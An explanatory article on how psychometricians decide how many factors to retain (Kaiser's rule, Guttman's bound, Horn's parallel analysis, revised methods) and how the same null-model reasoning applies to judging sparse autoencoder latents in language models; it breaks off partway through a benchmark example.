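# Deciding whether learned features in neural networks exceed what random structure produces

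## What is being decided when a factor or a feature is kept?

Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that explain the correlations among many measured variables using a few unobserved ones, called factors. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study test scores, and it became a central tool of psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from a much younger field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks such as large language models arrive at their outputs. An SAE splits a network's internal state into thousands of candidate features, many of which a person can describe in a phrase. Both techniques return candidates from any data, even data with nothing in it to find, so researchers have to decide which candidates to keep and on what grounds.

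### Four tests, four components

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, noticed that schoolchildren's marks in classics, French, English and mathematics were correlated. He concluded that such different subjects correlate because they all depend, to varying degrees, on one common function. He left open what that function was, writing that finding its psychological nature would be "a later and very different task".

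A small example from Deakin's *The Vectors of Mind* (2012) shows the arithmetic. It reworks figures that the statistician Harold Hotelling published in 1933. In the 1920s, 140 seventh-grade children took four tests: reading speed, reading "power", arithmetic speed and arithmetic "power". Their scores correlated as follows.

| | Reading speed | Reading power | Arithmetic speed | Arithmetic power |
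|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading speed | 1 | 0.698 | 0.264 | 0.081 |
| Reading power | 0.698 | 1 | −0.061 | 0.092 |
| Arithmetic speed | 0.264 | −0.061 | 1 | 0.594 |
| Arithmetic power | 0.081 | 0.092 | 0.594 | 1 |

Hotelling's method, principal component analysis, first rescales every test to a variance of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from child to child, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Next it finds the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are four sums, called components. In matrix terms, each set of weights *a* solves *Ra* = λ*a*, where *R* is the correlation matrix. The vector *a* is an eigenvector of *R*, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of that component. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the result that the variances of the components add up to the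 total variance of the variables. Much of the later argument depends on this property. Each of the four tests has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues sum to 4 and average 1.

The variances of the four components are 1.847, 1.464, 0.522 and 0.166, or 46.2, 36.6, 13.1 and 4.2 per cent of the total. The first component correlates positively with all four tests, and Hotelling interpreted it as general ability. The second correlates positively with the reading tests and negatively with the arithmetic tests, so he interpreted it as a difference between verbal and arithmetical ability. He interpreted the third as a contrast between speed and deliberation, and did not interpret the fourth.

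The analyst has to decide how many components to keep. A component's loadings, which are its correlations with the tests, can be used to predict the table of correlations between tests. The product of two tests' loadings is the correlation that the component implies between them. For reading power and arithmetic speed, the first component alone implies a correlation of 0.42, but the children's actual figure was −0.061. Adding the second component lowers the prediction to 0.003, which is close. All four components together reproduce the table exactly but simplify nothing, because each child is still described by four numbers. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70 per cent of the variance as a common, if subjective, cut-off, which would keep two components here. A cut-off of 90 per cent would keep three, and nothing in the children's scores favours one percentage over the other.

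Factor analysis proper makes a stronger assumption than this. In the common factor model, which Balboni, Castellani and Giovagnoli (2026), in *Exploratory Factor Analysis*, set out for practitioners, each score is a weighted sum of a few common factors plus a part unique to that test:

$$x_j = \ell_{j1}F_1 + \dots + \ell_{jm}F_m + u_j$$

Factor analysis divides a test's variance into the part it shares with the other tests through the factors (its communality) and a unique part, which includes measurement error. Principal component analysis works on the total variance without dividing it. A component is a sum computed from the scores, whereas a factor is something the analyst assumes underlies them, so nobody can determine a child's exact standing on it, only estimate it. Balboni and colleagues note that whether factors should be called causes has long been debated.

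Keeping a component means judging that the variance it explains is worth keeping, whereas keeping a factor means claiming that something unobserved makes the tests correlate. That claim is much easier to get wrong, and the mathematics does little to prevent the mistake. Deakin reports a later statistician's complaint that adding one more reading test to Hotelling's battery would have changed all the coefficients. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone, whose conversations with Hotelling prompted the 1933 paper, preferred factors that made psychological sense and arrived at seven components of intelligence, with no general ability among them.

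### From activations to latents

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a list of numbers called the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 entries. We can think of the tokens as the children and the entries as the tests.

Most entries respond to several unrelated things, so interpreting them takes more than labelling each with one recognisable property of the text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, each as a direction in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this idea in very small networks by examining what a slight nonlinearity changes. A purely linear model can do no better than store the principal components, which never outnumber its dimensions.

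Two features can share a single dimension if both are rare. Suppose one pushes the number up and the other pushes it down. They seldom occur together, so a positive number nearly always means the first is present, and a negative number the second. A decoder that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU) can read the upward feature, and a ReLU with its input's sign reversed can read the downward one. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the features become rarer, the share of variance that the ReLU decoder fails to explain goes to zero, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With many features, the directions overlap at different angles, so reading one feature picks up a little of the others. Sparsity, meaning that few features are present at once, keeps this interference tolerable.

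An SAE is an attempt to undo the superposition without knowing the features in advance. Its encoder takes an activation **x** and computes one non-negative number for each entry of a large dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

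Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small, averaged over many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is λ times the sum of the entries of **z**, and it drives most of them to zero. It also shrinks the entries that ought to be large, which is one reason many newer designs replace the penalty with a hard limit on the number of nonzero entries. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest entries for each token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of *k* per token across a whole batch, so some tokens keep more entries than others.

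Each entry of **z**, together with its encoder weights and decoder direction, is a latent. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives its usual range as 20 to 200. The dictionary has far more latents than this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) train SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 latents, 32 for each activation dimension. At an L0 of 80, about one latent in 920 is active on a given token.

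In Hotelling's case, the method could return at most four components and ranked them by variance, so deciding how many to keep meant choosing where to cut the list. The user of an SAE fixes the size of the dictionary before training, and the latents overlap and have no natural order, so the user has to decide which latents to accept as real.

The other difference is in terminology. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers call a "feature", among them a direction in activation space, an element of an SAE's dictionary and a node in a circuit. The paper attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. It helps to use "latent" for the unit of the SAE and "feature" for the property it is supposed to represent. A latent is then like a component, since anyone with the weights can compute it, and a feature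 is like a factor. Much of the trouble starts when researchers treat evidence about the latent as evidence about the feature.

### What counts as a good score

*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts the usual measures into structural ones, which concern reconstruction and sparsity, and functional ones. The main structural measure besides L0 is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always answering with the average activation:

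$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}] \rVert^2}$$

A related measure, loss recovered, is how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 0 means it predicts only as well as it does with the activation set to zero, and a score of 1 means it predicts as well as it does with the original activation.

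Good reconstruction alone is weak evidence that an SAE explains anything. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE of unlimited width could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate latent for each one, and would explain nothing. Researchers therefore also use the other measures. For auto-interpretability, a language model reads passages on which a latent fires, describes what they have in common, and uses the description to predict which new passages will make the latent fire. The score is the accuracy of these predictions. Sparse probing starts from a concept that people have already labelled, such as positive sentiment, picks the one or few latents that best separate examples of the concept from other examples, and measures how well a simple classifier does with only those latents. Causal editing changes latents and checks how the model's answers change.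 In the standard version, the experimenter moves latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and tests whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

### Null models, and what "random" refers to

A score on any of these scales needs a baseline for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with partly random components score close to fully trained ones, so a score of 0.9 may be impressive or may be what the procedure produces even without full training.

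The comparison comes from a null model, which is an explicit procedure for producing data, networks or dictionaries that lack the structure under test but otherwise resemble the real thing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how to do this for neural networks. The researcher chooses a score for how well an explanation fits, then builds many randomised versions of the network that keep its architecture but break the mechanism in question. The researcher reruns the whole interpretability method on each version and checks where the real network's score falls among the random ones. The paper names several ways to randomise, from redrawing all the weights to shuffling the labels. Each preserves a different part of the original setup, so they are not interchangeable.

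With test scores, one can randomise only the data, either by drawing random numbers for 140 imaginary children or by shuffling each column of real scores so that a child's reading mark is no longer paired with the same child's arithmetic mark. With an SAE, one can introduce randomness in three places. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use two of them in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. In one control, they keep the trained network but replace every incoming token's vector with fresh noise, so that a word gets a different vector each time it appears. In their main comparisons, they keep the text and randomise the network, either by redrawing the weights with the mean and variance of the trained ones or by using the network as it was before training. They then train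 an ordinary SAE on the resulting activations.

Korznikov and colleagues randomise the dictionary and leave the text and network unchanged. In one variant they freeze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in another they let the directions move only a short way from those values. In a third they freeze the encoder weights, which largely determines in advance which activations will trigger each latent.

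| Randomised | Left as it was | What a clear gap speaks against |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The method; for an SAE, also the trained network | The method finds this much in noise |
| The network's weights | The text, the architecture and the training of the SAE | Text and architecture are enough without training |
| Part of the SAE | The text and the trained network | Arbitrary directions or firing patterns do as well |

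"Random" baselines are seldom fully random. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns, through its encoder, which of 73,728 random directions to combine for each activation. This makes it a strong baseline, and a small gap between it and a fully trained SAE has more than one possible explanation.

### Four claims about a latent

Suppose that a latent fires on legal terminology. Someone who decides to keep it could be claiming any of four things.

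1. The latent exceeds sampling noise: the pattern belongs to the activations in general and is no accident of the tokens that happened to be in the sample. In psychometrics this is the pressing worry. Because of sampling error, as *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* explains, an eigenvalue can rise above 1 with no further factor behind it. Samples of text are far bigger than samples of children. In a run of 500 million tokens, the size that Korznikov and colleagues use, an average latent at an L0 of 80 fires about 540,000 times. For rare latents, and for scores that rest on a few dozen passages, chance is still a live explanation.

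2. It exceeds simple statistics of the data. The word "plaintiff" enters the network as the same vector every time and keeps company with "defendant". A latent could pick that up from the text with hardly any help from the network. Whoever makes this claim has to say which statistics count as simple: how often words occur, for instance, or which words occur side by side.

3. It reflects something the network learned. Here the comparison is with the same architecture before or without training. *Position* (2026) treats the matter as an open problem, that of telling surface patterns in the input from structure that reveals the model's processing, and both of these from structure that is best ascribed to the minds of the researchers.

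4. The network uses it. Later layers respond to the legal direction, and the output would differ without it. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, draw the line with the example of sentiment: a latent may predict the sentiment of a text, or serve as a handle for steering it, or carry the model's own judgement of it, and each of these needs its own test.

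A latent can pass the test for one of the four claims without passing the tests for those listed before it. A latent that fires on the single word "plaintiff" may reflect only the identity of the token, yet the network may still depend on it, because the word just read is useful for predicting the next one. Training can also leave a regularity in the activations that no later layer uses. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, grade evidence on a scale of six levels, from the presence of a feature in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. A successful probe is near the bottom of the scale, and the levels near the top require interventions.

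## Why does the eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule keep too many factors?

The best-known retention rule, the Kaiser criterion, keeps components with eigenvalues above 1, so it would keep two of Hotelling's four. Dropping the other two seems reasonable because a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single test does. The American psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed the rule in 1960. He based it on a theorem about populations but applied it to samples, which causes most of its problems.

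### Guttman's lower bound

The theorem is in Guttman (1954), in *Some Necessary Conditions for Common-Factor Analysis*. Guttman took a correlation matrix *R* and subtracted each variable's unique variance from the diagonal. In the common factor model, the rank of the remaining matrix is the number of common factors. He considered the smallest rank *r* that any admissible choice of unique variances could produce, and proved that

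$$r \ge s_1,$$

where *s*₁ is the number of eigenvalues of *R* that are at least 1.

Suppose that *r* factors produce all the correlations among the variables. If the weights in a weighted sum of the variables cancel every factor, the sum contains only the variables' unique parts. These parts are uncorrelated with each other and none has a variance above 1, so the sum can't have a variance above 1 either if the squared weights add up to 1. Cancelling *r* factors puts only *r* constraints on the weights, so at most *r* components can have eigenvalues above 1.

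This is a lower bound, and the true number of factors may be higher. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, work out a simple case. Several factors all correlate with one another at ρ, and each has *J* variables of its own with the same loading *a*. Every population eigenvalue that belongs to a factor, apart from the first, is then

$$1 + (J-1)a^2 - J\rho a^2.$$

With three variables per factor (*J* = 3), loadings of 0.7 and a correlation between factors of ρ = 0.8, the eigenvalue is 0.80, so the rule would exclude a real factor even if the researcher tested the whole population. The eigenvalue exceeds 1 only if ρ is below (*J* − 1)/*J*, however strong the loadings are.

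Guttman's theorem alone implies that the rule should err by keeping too few factors, but the theorem covers only correlations free of sampling error. Pearson, Mundfrom and Piccone (2013) write in *A Comparison of Ten Methods for Determining the Number of Factors* that Guttman emphasised this restriction and Kaiser ignored it. In *Evaluation of Factor Analytic Research Procedures by Means of Simulated Correlation Matrices*, Tucker, Koopman and Linn (1969) accepted the theorems for matrices built from the model but questioned their relevance to observed data.

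### Kaiser's reliability argument

Kaiser had a second justification, which concerned reliability: the share of a score's variance that is not measurement error. The usual estimate for a total score made up of *k* items is coefficient alpha,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_X^2}\right),$$

where *s*ᵢ² is the variance of item *i* and *s*_X² the variance of the total. If the items are unrelated, the total varies exactly as much as the items' variances added together, and alpha is 0. Positive correlations between the items make the total vary more, and alpha rises towards 1.

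A component is also a total, with each standardised test multiplied by its weight. The variances of the weighted tests are the squared weights, which add up to 1, and the variance of the total is the eigenvalue λ. Substituting these gives

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}\right).$$

The coefficient is 0 at an eigenvalue of 1 and negative below it. A reliability should in theory lie between 0 and 1, as UCLA's *My Coefficient* notes, although estimates can fall below 0. Kaiser concluded that components with eigenvalues under 1 were not worth keeping. He discussed the formula again in *Coefficient Alpha for a Principal Component and the Kaiser-Guttman Rule* (1991), using Hotelling's original correlations. For Hotelling's four components, the formula gives 0.61, 0.42, −1.22 and −6.70.

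In 1988 Norman Cliff objected that Kaiser had misapplied the formula. According to *The Influence of Reliability on Four Rules* (Kanyongo, 2006), Cliff argued that a component's reliability depends on the reliability of the tests that go into it, so nobody can deduce it from the eigenvalue. Suppose that, in Hotelling's data, a tenth of each test's variance is measurement error and the errors are independent. A weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1 then has an error variance of 0.1. Hotelling's third component has a variance of 0.522, so about 81 per cent of its variance is not measurement error, yet Kaiser's formula gives it a reliability of −1.22.

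Kaiser (1992), in *On Cliff's Formula, the Kaiser-Guttman Rule, and the Number of Factors*, replied that both derivations were correct but started from different premises, since Cliff counted error within each test and Kaiser counted disagreement between tests. He added that Cliff's formula would be absurd as a retention rule, because with perfectly reliable measures, such as height, every component, however small, would count as perfectly reliable.

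Kaiser was right about that, but it does not justify his own rule. A negative alpha means that the weighted tests do not vary together as measures of one thing would, but the component may still be more than noise. *On Reliability and Number of Principal Components* (1992), a third contribution to the exchange, dismissed both the reliability approach and the rule. It recommended the scree test, in which the analyst plots the eigenvalues in order and looks for the point where the line flattens. Neither Kaiser's formula nor Cliff's includes the number of people tested, though the rule's worst failures depend on it.

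### What sampling does to eigenvalues

Suppose that 20 variables are uncorrelated in the population, so every eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1. In a sample of 200 people, the correlations scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The first component captures chance correlations that line up, which raises its eigenvalue above 1. The eigenvalues must add up to 20, so others fall below 1. McArdle (2016) gives this as the reason why about half of them end up on each side of 1.

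The mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the spread in 1967. Let γ be the number of variables divided by the number of people. In large samples of unrelated variables, the eigenvalues fall between

$$(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2.$$

For 20 variables and 200 people, γ is 0.1 and the limits are about 0.47 and 1.73. Almost half the eigenvalues lie above 1, so the Kaiser criterion would keep about nine factors when there are none. With 2,000 people the limits narrow to 0.81 and 1.21, but nearly half the eigenvalues are still above 1. Testing more people shrinks the eigenvalues of the false factors but doesn't much reduce their number, because the cut-off of 1 is near the middle of the eigenvalues that noise produces.

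The limits are exact only for very large tables of data. Raîche (2005), in *Critical Eigenvalue Sizes (Variances) in Standardized Residual Principal Components Analysis (PCA)*, simulated tables of pure noise in four sizes, and the average largest eigenvalue was slightly below the limit for each size.

| People | Variables | Upper limit | Average largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2.09 | 1.90 |
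| 300 | 60 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 500 | 30 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

Earlier researchers had suggested raising the threshold for randomness from 1 to 1.40, because the largest noise eigenvalue never exceeded 1.40 in their four simulations. Raîche tested this proposal and found that the largest eigenvalue exceeded 1.40 at least 95 per cent of the time at all four sizes. A higher constant fails, as 1 does, because the right value changes with the data.

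### How often the rule goes wrong

Real data usually contain some factors, and their strength affects how often the rule keeps too many. Strong factors take up much of the total variance, so the eigenvalues left over from noise average well below 1 and sampling error seldom raises them above it, whereas weak factors leave them close to 1. Braeken and van Assen show this with two uncorrelated factors, four variables for each, and samples of 100 people. The third eigenvalue averages 0.51 when the loadings are 0.8 but 1.10 when they are 0.4, so with the lower loadings the rule would typically keep a third factor that does not exist.

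The earlier simulations that Kanyongo reviews fit this account. Cattell and Jaspers found in 1967 that the rule was accurate with 10 to 30 variables and communalities around 0.8, but kept too many factors with 40 variables and communalities around 0.4. Linn reported in 1968 that it overestimated the number of components by 66 per cent on average. In Zwick and Velicer's 1986 study, it gave the correct number only 22 per cent of the time.

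Pearson and colleagues report a much higher success rate for the rule, 79 per cent over 216,000 simulated samples. Their design included many easy cases, though, and accuracy varied greatly between conditions. With uniformly high communalities and twelve variables per factor, the rule was almost always right. When communalities varied widely and there were six factors with twelve variables each, it kept an average of 7.1 factors too many in samples of 200 and 2.6 too many in samples of 500. With several factors and only four variables per factor, it tended to keep too few, as expected of a lower bound.

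In the simulations by Pearson and colleagues, the rule kept too many factors in 17 per cent of samples and too few in 4 per cent. Kaiser's 1992 reply had claimed that the two errors are about equally likely. The ratio depends on which conditions they simulated, but the large errors were all overestimates. The rule kept as many as eleven factors too many, and hardly ever kept more than one too few.

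Adding variables can make the rule keep even more excess factors. *A Note on Lower Bounds for the Number of Common Factors* (Browne, 1967) proved that Guttman's bounds cannot decrease as variables are added. In a population this is harmless, because the bound never exceeds the true number of factors. In a sample, each batch of weakly related variables adds noise eigenvalues, some of them above 1.

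### Why people went on using it

Kaiser's eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule is very easy to apply. SPSS and SAS, two of the main statistical packages, made it their default, and Pearson and colleagues cite the default as a likely reason for the rule's survival. John Horn's 1965 remedy takes its thresholds from random data of the same size, so it needs a simulation for every dataset. In Horn's own example, which used 65 ability measures from 297 people, Kaiser's rule gave 16 factors and Horn's method gave 9.

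Some analysts also thought that extra factors did little harm. According to Kanyongo, they reasoned that each further component explains less variance than the one before, so wrongly adding a fifth should do less harm than wrongly dropping a fourth, and that a trivial component is easy to recognise and discard later. Fava and Velicer tested this in 1992 and found that one or two extra components did little harm. Many extra components did real harm, especially with low loadings and small samples, the conditions in which Kaiser's rule is most likely to produce them. The psychologist William Revelle, whom McArdle quotes, considered Kaiser's rule the worst way to choose the number of factors, although he thought there was no best one.

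### The empirical Kaiser criterion

Braeken and van Assen repair the rule by letting the threshold change. For *J* variables, *n* people and observed eigenvalues *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on, the threshold for the *j*th eigenvalue is

$$l_j^{\text{EKC}} = \max\left(\frac{J - \sum_{i<j} l_i}{J - j + 1}\,\bigl(1+\sqrt{J/n}\bigr)^2,\; 1\right).$$

The analyst goes down the list and stops at the first eigenvalue that does not exceed its threshold. For the first eigenvalue the fraction equals 1, so the threshold is the upper Marchenko–Pastur limit. After that, the fraction is the average variance left per remaining component. With 20 variables and 200 people, as before, the first threshold is 1.73. If the first eigenvalue is 6, the other 19 sum to 14, and the second threshold drops to 1.28. A second eigenvalue of 1.4 would then pass, although it would have failed against 1.73.

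The floor of 1 also changes the result for Hotelling's data. With four tests and 140 children, the first threshold is 1.37 and the next two are 1, so the method keeps two components. Without the floor, the third threshold would be 0.47, and the method would also keep the third component, whose eigenvalue is 0.522. Braeken and van Assen defend the floor partly with Kaiser's reliability argument, which Cliff disputed. Their other reason is more convincing. Two questionnaire items with nearly the same wording correlate strongly and can produce a small factor of their own. The floor removes many of these factors, which are not sampling noise but are not what the researcher is looking for.

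In simulations with 2,500 datasets per condition, the new criterion correctly found no factors in 94 to 99 per cent of datasets of unrelated variables. On the same data, Kaiser's original rule always kept more than two factors when there were eight or more variables. The conditions under which the new criterion should work were derived in advance. When these conditions held for correlated factors with acceptable scales (reliable enough, with related items), it was right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Horn's method. When success could not be guaranteed, it was right only 26 per cent of the time.

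The criterion performs poorly on short scales whose factors correlate. With three items per factor, the sample eigenvalue of a real factor can exceed the noise threshold but still fall below 1. In one such condition, the criterion succeeded only 15 per cent of the time. Removing the floor of 1 raised the lowest success rate across the predicted conditions to 71 per cent. When three factors of three items each correlated at 0.75, the criterion never found all three, even with 500 people. The formula for population eigenvalues predicts this failure, since 0.75 is above the limit of two-thirds for three items.

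The same weakness appeared in a real questionnaire, whose 16 items measure four closely related kinds of guilt and shame. The criterion gave four factors in a sample of 225 people but three in a sample of 862, where the fourth eigenvalue was 0.981, just below one. Horn's method gave two in both samples. The simulations used simple structures, with equal loadings and each item belonging to one factor, and Braeken and van Assen say that more complex structures still need testing.

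### Fixed cut-offs for latents

Researchers who work with SAEs also use fixed cut-offs. They might count a latent as a match for a known feature, or for a latent in another SAE, when the cosine similarity between the two directions is above 0.8 (it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). They might call a latent interpretable when its auto-interpretability score is above 0.7. These cut-offs have the same problem as Kaiser's cut-off of 1 if nobody has worked out what chance alone would produce in the case at hand.

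The cosine similarity expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. In a toy model with ten dimensions, about one random direction in 640 has a cosine above 0.8 with any given target, so a dictionary of a few thousand random directions would almost certainly contain a "match". In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the best match among 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09. A cut-off of 0.8 is therefore extremely strict for Gemma-2-2B, though it is lax for the toy model. Even in Gemma-2-2B, beating random directions may prove little, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Two dictionaries fitted to the same activations may agree simply because both follow the directions of greatest variance.

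The number of test passages in auto-interpretability plays the same role as sample size in factor analysis. If a latent fires on half the passages and the language model predicting its behaviour guesses at random, the model must get at least 15 of 20 passages right to score above 0.7, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. In a dictionary of 73,728 such latents, about 1,500 would pass by chance. With 100 passages each, about one would. The mix of passages also matters, because if a latent is silent on nine passages out of ten, answering "silent" every time scores 0.9.

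## How does parallel analysis compare real data with random data, and how often is it right?

Horn's alternative to the Kaiser criterion compares each observed eigenvalue with the eigenvalues of random data of the same size. Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, proposed using variables known to be unrelated to measure how much sampling error contributes to each eigenvalue, then subtracting that amount. Later authors named the method parallel analysis. John McArdle, Horn's colleague and former student, writes in Psychometrika that Horn thought of it as a temporary fix until others developed more formal procedures. By 2016 the 1965 paper had more than 3,300 citations.

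### The procedure

For *N* people and *P* variables, the analyst goes through four steps.

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Fill a table of *N* rows and *P* columns with independent random numbers, usually from a normal distribution. Compute and sort its eigenvalues in the same way.
3. Repeat step 2 many times. Average all the largest eigenvalues, then all the second-largest, and so on, which gives one threshold for each rank.
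4. Go down the list of real eigenvalues and keep each component whose eigenvalue exceeds the threshold of the same rank. Stop at the first one that does not.

Horn described the comparison as a subtraction. If *l*ⱼ is the *j*th real eigenvalue and *r̄*ⱼ the average *j*th random one, the analyst keeps the component when

$$l_j - (\bar{r}_j - 1) > 1.$$

Unrelated variables have population eigenvalues of 1, so the term in brackets estimates the sampling error at that rank. The condition is the same as *l*ⱼ > *r̄*ⱼ.

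*Implementing Horn's parallel analysis for principal component analysis and factor analysis* (Dinno, 2009) works through a simulated dataset with 250 cases and 20 variables. Four components produce half of the variance, and the other half is noise unique to each variable. The thresholds come from 600 random datasets.

| Rank | Observed eigenvalue | Random average | Adjusted eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
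| 1 | 5.01 | 1.52 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 4.15 | 1.45 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 1.37 | 2.45 |
| 4 | 1.66 | 1.25 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.50 |

Kaiser's rule keeps five components because the fifth eigenvalue is above 1. Parallel analysis keeps the correct four because that eigenvalue is below 1.21, the average fifth eigenvalue of random data this size.

### Choices within the method

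In pure noise, the largest eigenvalue exceeds its own average in nearly half of all samples, so Horn's method, which uses the average as the threshold, will find a factor in nearly half of the datasets that have none. In 1995 Louis Glorfeld proposed using the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues instead, which should reduce these false positives to 5 per cent. Braeken and van Assen tested this version on unrelated variables in 15 combinations of sample size and number of variables. In every combination, it correctly found no factors in 94 to 96 per cent of datasets.

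A higher threshold also misses more real factors. Braeken and van Assen cite a 2013 simulation study in which parallel analysis kept somewhat too few factors with the average, and far too few with the 95th percentile, when the factors were highly correlated. *Risky Business* reports that another comparison, by Cho, Li and Bandalos, did not clearly favour the percentile over the average. The percentile is better for someone who wants a known rate of false alarms, although the 5 per cent rate holds only for the first factor.

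Horn asked only for a "sufficiently large" number of random datasets. Dinno's software generates 30 per variable by default, and Braeken and van Assen used 100 in total. Estimating a percentile takes more datasets than estimating an average, because with 100 datasets the 95th percentile depends on about five values. Dinno gives 5,000 as an example for the percentile version. The distribution of the random numbers matters less. Dinno points out that the analysis standardises every variable, and that simulations with differently distributed random numbers gave much the same results. Some researchers avoid choosing a distribution by shuffling each column of the real data instead of drawing new numbers.

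Analysts also choose between components and common factors. The version described so far uses the ordinary correlation matrix, with 1s on the diagonal. The common-factor version replaces each 1 with an estimate of the variable's communality, in both the real and the random data. In a very large sample of unrelated variables, all the eigenvalues would then be 0, so the analyst keeps factors with adjusted eigenvalues above 0. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* uses the component version because earlier studies often found it more accurate, even though the common-factor version seems the natural choice for finding factors. Braeken and van Assen suggest that the common-factor version is often less accurate because the communalities are estimates and add their own errors.

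### The wrong comparison for the second factor

Fully random data are a suitable comparison for the first eigenvalue, because the question is whether the real data contain any factor at all. Once the analyst has accepted a first factor, the question is whether there is a second, so the random data should then contain one factor too. Richard Harshman and John Reddon raised this objection to parallel analysis in 1983.

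The total variance is fixed, so a large first eigenvalue leaves less for the others. Suppose 20 variables have a first eigenvalue of 8. The other 19 eigenvalues then share 12 units of variance and average 0.63. In random data, where the first eigenvalue might be 1.5, the other 19 share 18.5 units and average 0.97. The second real eigenvalue therefore has to exceed one from a random set that shares about 50% more variance.

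Braeken and van Assen give an example with four factors that correlate at 0.6, each with five variables that load on it at 0.564. They also give two of the factors a pair of near-duplicate variables. Their formula, which ignores these pairs, gives population eigenvalues of about 5.14, 1.32, 1.32 and 1.32 for the factors. In a simulated sample of 200 people, parallel analysis kept only one factor. Random data of this size has a second eigenvalue of about 1.5, so the three smaller factors were unlikely to be kept.

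Several methods replace the fully random data with data that contain the factors already accepted. Samuel Green and colleagues published a revised parallel analysis of this kind in 2012. To test the *j*th eigenvalue, the analyst fits a model with *j* − 1 factors to the real data, simulates many datasets from that model and uses the 95th percentile of their *j*th eigenvalues as the threshold. The test of the first eigenvalue is the same as in ordinary parallel analysis, because a model with no factors produces unrelated variables. André Achim's next eigenvalue sufficiency test, from 2017, similarly starts with no factors and keeps adding one until the current model could produce the next real eigenvalue by chance.

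John Ruscio and Brendan Roche's comparison data method, also from 2012, uses the whole list of eigenvalues. The analyst simulates datasets from models with one factor, two factors and so on, and measures how far each simulated list is from the real one by the root-mean-square difference between eigenvalues of the same rank. The analyst stops adding factors when one more no longer brings the simulated lists significantly closer to the real list.

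Braeken and van Assen compared two of these methods with ordinary parallel analysis and their own empirical Kaiser criterion, which uses a formula to lower its thresholds as earlier factors account for more of the variance. They tested a hard case with three factors, only three items per factor, and a reliability of 0.6. With 500 people, the methods found all three factors in the following percentages of datasets.

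| Correlation between factors | Parallel analysis | Empirical Kaiser criterion | Revised parallel analysis | Comparison data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.50 | 17 | 97 | 99 | 93 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

At a correlation of 0.5, changing the comparison raises the success rate from 17 per cent to more than 90, but it can't make up for too little data. With 100 people and the same correlation, revised parallel analysis was right 7 per cent of the time, and the other three methods were right even less often. The two simulation methods take much more computing, and their thresholds depend on how well the analyst's fitted model describes the factors already accepted.

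### Six AI benchmarks

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies parallel analysis to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do) in place of psychological tests. The largest set has six benchmarks, and nine models had scores on all of them. MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover general knowledge, GSM8K and MATH cover mathematics, GPQA Diamond covers science, and HumanEval covers programming. To get the thresholds, Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times and took the 95th percentile at each rank.

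| | Observed eigenvalue | Threshold | Shuffled tables with a larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.73 | 2.91 | 0.02% |
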